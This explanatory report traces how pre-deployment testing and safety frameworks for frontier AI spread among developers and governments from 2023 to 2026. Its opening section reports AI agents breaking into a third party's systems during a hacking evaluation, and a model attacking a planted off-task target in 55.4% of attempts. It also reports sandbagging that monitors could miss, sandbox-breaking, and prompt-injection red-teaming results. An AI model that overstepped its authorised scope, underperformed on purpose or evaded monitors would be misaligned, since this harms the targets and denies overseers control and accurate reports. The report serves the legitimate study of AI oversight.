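# How Pre-Deployment Testing of Frontier AI Spread Among Developers and Governments, 2023–2026

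## What is pre-deployment testing, and when is a practice a norm?

Pre-deployment testing means checking an artificial intelligence model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it. It applies mainly to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Testers examine whether a model could, for example, help a novice build a biological weapon or break into a well-defended computer network, and whether its safeguards would prevent it from doing so when asked. Since 2023 the leading developers have publicly promised to run such tests, and government institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere have obtained early access to models to run their own.

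Much of this testing is done under safety frameworks, the published policies in which a developer states which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. According to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of them into legal requirements.

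Five developers come up most often: OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse, and before it Llama) and xAI (Grok). The UK institute opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute in 2025. The US institute, a small division of the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Among private evaluators, METR, an American non-profit, measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own, and Apollo Research, a London group, looks for models that deceive the people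 overseeing them. Developers still do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026).

### One model on its way to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because the company published an account of the weeks before the release as well as the usual test results.

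To train a model, the developer first feeds it a vast quantity of data, then refines it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for the results the developer wants. Staff save copies during training, known as checkpoints, and can test any of them. The tests can themselves do damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents running a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened network controls and monitoring. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August.

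By then OpenAI had a separate reason for caution about Astra. On 7 August it said that, after internal evaluations, it "cannot rule out" that the model has critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, the safety framework OpenAI first published in December 2023. The framework requires OpenAI to evaluate a model before deployment and match its safeguards to the model's capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

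A company's own staff use a new model well before its customers do, so the model can also be tested just before internal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new "blocking" alignment evaluations at this point, followed by a period of restricted use before Astra became more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the company's review before internal deployment. Alignment evaluations test what a model tends to do when left to itself. In one such evaluation, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted an additional target in the surrounding infrastructure, where the model had no legitimate reason to look. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting and without production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned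 problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts. OpenAI added that a rate of zero on two planted targets does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as aid a weapons program or attack a network. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish when given only a general goal. The model Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark called ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen the answers in training. So OpenAI staff built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public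 more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with human experts on a hardened browser, it also built an attack that took control of the host machine when the browser opened a single file. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran these tests and judged the results. Another weakness of the method is that a model can hide its capabilities. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform, the company's monitors could miss it. There is no agreement on what testing must include to count as adequate.

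Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave or help with harm. It tests how well a model's safeguards work, while a capability evaluation measures how dangerous the model could be. The attackers can be people or other models, and OpenAI uses both. On its set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can learn to resist only the attacks in its training data, so for other sets of jailbreaks OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model whose output it had excluded from Astra's training.

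Outside testers can enter at several stages, but most start late, when a near-final version exists. Gray Swan, a company that builds red-teaming tools, ran 1,810 attacks that hid hostile instructions in material the agent had to read. Given 15 attempts per scenario, the attackers succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Governments take part through access agreements, voluntary arrangements that let a government institute test a developer's model, often before release. The UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 under such an arrangement, alongside two other outside testers, METR and Frontier Design, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). That was in November. In September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, had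 relayed reports that the institute would get no access to new models from either OpenAI or Anthropic.

The developer then decides whether to release the model and who can use it. OpenAI released Astra broadly but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model released under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations must apply for Mythos. In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Because access widens in steps, people can disagree about which step counts as the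 release, and therefore about whether a given test came before it. For example, a test may come before the public launch but after months of use by staff.

The developer reports the results in a system card, which it publishes with the model to describe the tests and known risks. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic also reported that METR's findings on automated AI research agreed with its own.

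Developers revise cards after publication. On 9 September, OpenAI rewrote parts of the alignment section of Astra's card to spell out what the tests could not show, and on 22 September it corrected the health scores because it had misconfigured the original evaluation. OpenAI also runs automatic monitors over all the work the deployed model does with tools for outside customers.

The sequence once ended in a single check before launch, but that description is out of date. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development. OpenAI had reached much the same view in August, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) discussed safeguards across all stages of training.

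### Practice, promise, norm and law

In one test from that sequence, a developer checks before release whether its new model can break into hardened computer systems. If the developer runs this test each time only because its engineers find the results useful, the test is a practice, and outsiders have no particular grounds for complaint if the engineers drop it.

Once the developer publicly commits to the test, as OpenAI did in its Preparedness Framework, it has made a promise. Outsiders can hold the company to that promise, but not its rivals, and the company can revise the document. A promise also needs some content. OpenAI has said that it is committed to working alongside governments, safety institutes and civil society on models like Astra, but this doesn't commit it to any particular test or date.

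A norm applies even to companies that never promised to follow it. The political scientist Martha Finnemore uses the usual definition of a norm as an expectation, shared within a group, about how a particular kind of actor should behave. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore 2017) explains that announcing a rule does not create a norm. The US government did not create one by condemning commercial cyber espionage; a norm began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries signed on. Finnemore also distinguishes norms from principles, such as the principle that AI should be safe, because a principle can leave open who has to do what.

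On this definition, the hacking test is a norm if developers, governments and evaluators broadly expect any company that builds frontier models to run it, and criticize a company that does not. Promises in twelve companies' safety frameworks are not enough to show a norm; there must also be evidence that people expect a thirteenth company to do the same. The best evidence usually comes from cases where a developer skips the test. It supports a norm if others object and the developer makes excuses, because an excuse concedes that the rule applies, whereas a reply that the test was never its job does not.

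Pre-deployment testing becomes law when a legislature requires it and a regulator or court can penalize a company for skipping it. Law can strengthen a norm, and many professional norms in computing began as best practice and later became statute. But a legal text does not prove that anyone shares the belief behind it. Finnemore's example is Saudi Arabia, which has signed the convention on eliminating discrimination against women. Not all the bodies that run tests want the law to require them. The AI Security Institute, for example, says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

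The four do not always occur together. A company can run the hacking test for years without promising to. It can also promise the test, or be legally required to run it, without changing its actual work. Organizational scholars call this second pattern decoupling.

### Three explanations for one signature

Testing may have spread from a few developers to most of the leading ones, and from them to governments, because the people involved came to accept it as binding or to take it for granted. If this explanation, called internalization, is right, they would keep testing even when it was expensive and nobody was looking.

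The imitation explanation is that organizations adopted testing because others had, without judging its worth for themselves. If so, their frameworks and agreements would probably resemble each other closely, even in features that suit one company but not another.

A developer engages in reputational signaling when it promises to test in order to persuade governments, customers or investors that it is responsible. It would then likely put more effort into the testing those groups can see than into the rest.

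A developer might sign an access agreement with the UK institute for several reasons. Its chief executive may think it wrong to release an untested model. Its lawyers may have noticed that two rivals had signed, and nobody wanted to be the exception. Its sales team may have been asking for something to show to banks. The signature looks the same in every case, and a company can have more than one of these motives.

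Finnemore's account makes the motives even harder to separate. She writes that actors who dislike a norm conform because they want to keep their standing in a group, because they value the group's goals, or both. She describes how promoters of a norm appeal to actors' desire for a good reputation, and how companies that adopted a voluntary US government cybersecurity framework used it to signal their intentions and build trust with suppliers and governments. Signaling can therefore help a norm spread, and some actors who begin by signaling may come to believe in the norm, roughly as the three-stage life cycle model of norms describes.

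How a company acts after signing is better evidence, particularly when keeping the promise means giving something up, but even that seldom settles the matter. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up a release in the middle of what Bloomberg calls a heated battle with Anthropic for business customers. People who believed in testing would have done that, but so would a company that was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, as OpenAI was by November, and had to avoid another incident. Imitation explains the decision less well, though a company can copy a rival's caution as easily as its written policies.

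Governments complicate all three explanations because they can punish companies as well as praise them. According to the Associated Press, the US institute's first arrangements with developers were voluntary, but the government that requested them could also regulate. OpenAI's June 2026 preview of GPT-5.6 raised questions about government involvement and about who gets powerful models first (Harvey, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Arrived with a New Kind of Release Gate*, 2026). A developer that tests because it fears regulation has not internalized the practice, although its staff may come to accept the routine after some years. If one government asks five companies for the same thing, their policies will look alike even if none copied another. A promise made to an official who could otherwise impose a rule is partly a concession, so it is weak evidence that the company wanted to impress anyone.

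## How did the White House commitments grow from seven companies to fifteen?

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House, among other things, to red-team their new models. This was the first major promise about testing that AI developers made to a government, and the officials who received it were already working on rules. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

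### Before the promises

OpenAI had already let outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. They included a team from the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit. The team, which later became METR, examined whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, though it worked with earlier versions than the one OpenAI released. OpenAI arranged the testing itself and had not promised any government that it would do the same for its next model.

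In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House said it wanted to underscore their responsibility to build in safeguards against harm to individuals and society. At the companies' request, the White House hosted another meeting on cybersecurity threats and best practices. All four companies signed the commitments in July, together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi.

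### What the seven promised

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In outline, the companies promised to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outsiders;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft;
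4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses;
5. help users recognize AI-generated audio and images, for example by watermarking them;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should and should not use them;
7. do research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The commitment on testing is fairly specific about what to test for and vague about nearly everything else. It comes first in the list, and in it the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" for misuse, risks to society and threats to national security. For "all major public releases of new models within scope", they promise a detailed red-teaming regime that draws on "independent domain experts". They must give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological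 weapons, cyber attacks, the effects of a model using tools or controlling physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. The Alignment Research Center's team had already examined GPT-4 for self-copying, so on that item OpenAI was promising to continue something it had done before.

The commitment on red-teaming does not specify when the tests must take place. The White House said in its announcements that they would come before release, but the commitment itself refers only to testing "for" public releases. Under the sixth commitment, a company's reports should include the results of adversarial testing done to judge whether a model was fit for deployment, which implies that the tests come before deployment. The promise of a detailed regime does not cover models that a company uses only in-house, because they have no public release.

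The seven companies also did not promise to act on what testers found. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research group GovAI, pointed out that the commitments leave open whether senior staff must see the red-team results before they decide on a release. They also asked whether outside testers would get the version about to be released or an earlier one that might still change, as happened with GPT-4. The companies did not say how they would decide whether to let anyone download a model's weights. Meta had allowed this for some of its most advanced models, but most of the others were reluctant to.

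Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection still thought the promise was demanding, calling it "pretty significant" that red-teamers would try to break a company's models and then share their methods with rival developers (Carrier Management, 2023). Sharing is probably the harder part, because a company benefits much more from finding its own flaws than from teaching competitors to find theirs. Four of the seven companies moved quickly on sharing. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for working out best practices. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

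The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the government had not explained how it would hold the companies to their commitments, and called on Congress and federal regulators to make enforceable rules instead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, identified one way to enforce the commitments. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. By signing, a company therefore took on a modest legal risk that it would have avoided by testing without a public promise.

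### A wider scope with lighter duties

On a call with reporters the day before the July announcement, White House officials would not confirm that any other companies would sign. But one official said others were welcome to join and expected them to "see how they also have an obligation" to meet the same standards (NPR, 2023). The official was speaking of the standards as a norm that applied even to companies that had promised nothing. Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, told NPR that big established companies like such arrangements because they expect the rules to suit them, while newcomers have no say.

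Most newcomers would have had to do very little under the July text, however. Where it mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

Under the July wording, a company whose best model is far behind GPT-4 can release a much better successor without putting it through the red-teaming regime or publishing a report on it, provided the successor is still weaker than GPT-4. It can do the same with later models for as long as it stays behind. How long that lasts depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at the level of GPT-4, which many developers have since passed. If it means the day of each release, the threshold rises with the frontier, and a company that always came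 second would never have to test a new model under these terms.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". The company in the example now has to red-team each more powerful successor, no matter how weak it is compared with GPT-4. It still does not have to test a small, cheap model that is weaker than its own flagship, even if most of its customers use the small one. The two wordings have the same effect for a company that leads the field, because any model that beats its own best also beats everyone else's.

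The new text also made the testing easier to satisfy. Testers now have to cover weapons, cyber attacks and the other subjects only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Companies do their red-teaming in line with privacy law and their contracts. The introduction now states that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. A company far behind the frontier could fairly argue that its model is too weak in biology to help anyone make a weapon, and skip that test. The company makes that judgment itself, though it can hardly be sure without running some test of the model's biology.

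It is unclear whether the September wording also applies to the seven companies that signed in July. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, write that the White House "modified the scope" when it announced the new signatories, and they treat the commitments as essentially the same for all sixteen companies.

### Who signed in September

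The most likely reason for the new wording is that few of the eight companies joining were competing to build the world's most capable model. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, and Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, hosted the announcement with the companies. The table gives the flagship model that Wang and colleagues identified for each company at the end of 2024.

| Company | Main business | Flagship model or product |
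|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Creative software | Firefly Image 3 |
| Cohere | Language models for businesses | Command R+ |
| IBM | Business software and services | Granite 3.0 |
| Nvidia | AI chips | Nemotron-4 340B |
| Palantir | Data-analysis software | AIP |
| Salesforce | Customer-management software | xGen |
| Scale AI | Training data and model evaluation | Donovan |
| Stability AI | Image generators | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |

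Cohere and Stability AI's main business was building models. Adobe, IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce trained models alongside a larger business. Palantir's and Scale AI's flagship products are built around models, and Wang and colleagues do not count Palantir as a frontier developer.

On a strict reading, the red-teaming commitment requires almost nothing of a company like Palantir, because the September scope covers models that the signatory produces. But the commitment's opening sentence mentions "models or systems", which gives such a company something to test. The developer of the underlying model can check whether it can explain how to make a pathogen, but only the company that connects the model to a customer's data and tools can check what it does in that setting. Tool use is also on the list of subjects for testers. This matters for products such as Scale AI's Donovan, which helps with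 military and intelligence planning.

It is hard to tell whether the companies read the promise this way. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that Palantir had red-teamed anything. Scale AI had red-teamed GPT-4 and tests other developers' models before release, but they found no account of it internally red-teaming Donovan or any other model it had built. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises without making clear which risks they covered. The study relied on what companies had published by the end of 2024, so it may have missed testing that went unreported. But the signatories had promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures in their public reports, so missing evidence matters more here than it would for, say, their security arrangements.

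Wang and colleagues blame part of this on the design of the commitments. Companies in very different positions made the same pledges, and even firms that largely do not make models pledged to protect model weights. They recommend writing commitments for each company or each layer of the supply chain, and note that the White House did this in 2024 with its commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties.

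All sixteen companies signed wording that the White House published, so the similarity of their pledges is weak evidence about their motives. The order in which they signed may be better evidence. The July companies generally scored higher in the study than the September ones, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the July companies' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the first signatories were partly promising to do what they already did, as OpenAI was with GPT-4.

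### Apple, and after the executive order

Apple signed in July 2024 while it was preparing to release Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, according to Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI* (2024). Rivals including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had signed a year earlier, so Apple may have wanted to match them, to reassure customers before the launch, or both. Four of the five developers whose models come up most often in debates about frontier testing signed in the first round, and the fifth, xAI, is not among the sixteen signatories.

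In July 2023 the White House called the pledges only a first step towards binding obligations, which would need new laws, and in September it called them "an important bridge to government action". Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said he would introduce legislation that built on them. President Biden's executive order on AI followed in October 2023. It built on the companies' commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

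President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The pledges predated it and did not depend on it, and Wang and colleagues write that they "were not undone". But the White House had never set up a way to monitor them, and the administration that had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities had left office. Following through on the pledges was now up to the companies. Anthropic, for example, published a page that lists each of its voluntary commitments alongside what it has done about it.

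The signatories said they intended the pledges to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not specify whose regulations would count, so a company that wanted to drop its pledge could argue that a state or European law had already replaced it.

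## How did safety frameworks spread among developers?

The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to test their models but did not say what they would do if a test went badly. Anthropic addressed this on 19 September 2023, when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. Under the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards were not ready. By early 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause.

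### From one company to twelve

OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI called the framework a "living document" and said the company was becoming more careful about catastrophic risk as its systems got closer to artificial general intelligence (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework.

A few days later, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The White House had collected pledges almost entirely from American companies, but the Seoul signatories included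 Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, Zhipu AI of China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. A few more companies signed later.

Naver and Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, published frameworks in mid-2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI published theirs in 2025, several of them around the February deadline. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had a framework, more than double the number at the start of the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six Seoul signatories that had still not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed at Seoul nor published one.

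The deadline probably explains much of the rush in 2025, since companies such as Amazon and Microsoft had gone more than a year after Anthropic's policy without writing one. It cannot explain the first three frameworks, which came out before the Seoul summit. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for the other two, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It says it had hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to improve their safeguards, and that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The dates fit this account, but they would also fit if all three companies were responding to the same worries.

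The footnotes of the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) give firmer evidence of borrowing. OpenAI writes there that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Later adopters could also work from summaries of what existing frameworks had in common, such as the Frontier Model Forum's 2024 analysis and similar ones by METR and the UK institute. Resemblance between frameworks does not by itself show copying.

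### From threshold to decision

Most frameworks set if-then rules, which require a company to have certain safeguards if its model can do a certain dangerous thing. OpenAI, for example, applied its rule for the most dangerous cyber abilities to Astra in 2026.

OpenAI first decides which abilities need a rule. It must be able to measure the ability and trace a plausible path from it to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that nobody could have caused in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to prevent once under way. On this basis, OpenAI currently tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

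In each area it sets two capability thresholds, High for models that make existing dangers significantly worse and Critical for models that create unprecedented ones. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can attack reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish without help. Astra met the much harder Critical standard.

The next step is evaluation, which OpenAI does during development and again before deployment. Because it now releases models more often, it relies on tests it can run at scale and checks them with occasional deeper studies. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI says it will either find a test that overcomes this or assume the model is more capable than its scores suggest. The company can act without proof that a model has crossed a threshold, as it did with Astra.

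The result determines the required safeguards. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it offers a High cyber model to outsiders, and safeguards against the model's own misbehavior before it uses the model widely in-house. It also needs security controls to protect the model from theft. At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In 2025 it had not yet specified those safeguards, so it said it would halt further development of any model that reached Critical until it had.

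Finally, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and the safeguards for its release together, so there was no period when the halt rule applied to a model it had officially rated Critical. Because OpenAI decides when to issue the rating, it has some control over when the rule applies.

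### What the frameworks share and where they differ

Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four kinds of danger. The usual ones are cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI, including AI that automates AI research. Only Google DeepMind covers all four. OpenAI does not track manipulation. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, as well as models that copy themselves, because it considers research into these dangers still immature. Most companies give no reason for what they leave out.

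Companies concerned about the same danger set different thresholds for it. For automated AI research, OpenAI's Critical threshold is either a superhuman AI researcher or a model that can produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress, or at models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly in 2026 and acknowledges that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

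Meta starts from the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as a fully automated attack on a large company's well-defended network, rather than from model abilities. For each outcome, it describes how it might unfold and which abilities a model would need. xAI included specific capability thresholds in its draft framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, scored above the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues.

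The companies also differ on how often to test. OpenAI measures the abilities it tracks for each deployment that its framework covers. Anthropic at first required a thorough assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods, or after three months of further improvements to the same model. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six so that its teams could spend less time running tests and more time developing better ones. Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of fine-tuning. These intervals matter less when a company releases a new model every few weeks, since most companies run some tests for each release anyway.

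The companies are vaguest about what they will do if the safeguards are not ready. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model it rates High until it has sufficiently minimized the risk. Most companies write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and do not make clear who makes the final decision.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. In their study, which appeared in December 2025, they graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight:

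- **identification**: how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm;
- **analysis**: how much risk it will accept and how it measures that risk;
- **treatment**: what safeguards it will use and how it checks them;
- **governance**: who makes decisions and who checks them.

Two researchers scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and two others then reviewed every score for consistency. A framework received 0% if the company did not mention the subject, and firm promises scored higher than hedged ones.

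| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
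| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

The twelve frameworks had a median score of 18%. A company that took the best provision on each criterion from any of them would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap by adopting provisions that others have already written. No company committed to a process for finding unforeseen dangers. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail the role of an executive responsible for risk.

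The low scores partly reflect the standard, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational because the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its practices. They also graded only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a score could understate or overstate how careful a company is in practice. This is one reason Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. A gap of a point or two in the middle of the table means little, but the gap between Anthropic and Cohere is too wide to be explained by one grader's judgment.

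Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for holding it to account. Outsiders cannot reliably use them to predict what a company will do, or to check afterwards whether it kept its commitments. The study also found that some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly justifying the change. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest scores, have both changed their frameworks to take competitors' actions into account.

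### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Before April 2025, OpenAI had said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. That month, it revised its framework and replaced this limit with a rule that it would not deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised framework, OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reported more narrowly that OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safety measures, provided the overall level of risk did not increase.

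That condition is weaker than it sounds. Once a dangerous model is widely available, a second one of the same kind may add little danger, so a company could fairly easily argue that its own release makes no difference. Under the clause, OpenAI would make that judgment about its own model.

Safety and security experts were divided over OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework, and several praised the company for publishing the framework at all. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the changes as an improvement and promised "stronger requirements" for safeguards.

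### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy had a similar exception from the beginning. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. These passages were easy to miss. In the GovAI commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the provision an escape clause in a footnote and say that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding.

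In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, omitted that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the demanding safeguards, such as protection against model theft by hackers working for a state, are among the recommendations.

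Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do. It says that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

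Anthropic says that experience with the old policy also changed its mind. It had expected models to cross the thresholds at clear moments, when it could show governments and competitors that AI had become dangerous. But its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, though the results do not show that it is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Meanwhile, the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth, and some of the safeguards for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also reasoned that a company that must pause when its model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to admit that it has crossed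 it.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective problem is real and that it is better for a company to admit it will not follow a promise than to leave that promise in its policy. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have attracted public scrutiny and possibly regulators. A pause would have been a credible warning because it required a sacrifice from the company, and it might have persuaded others to act. If Anthropic instead reports high risk and justifies the release anyway, the report will not have the same effect.

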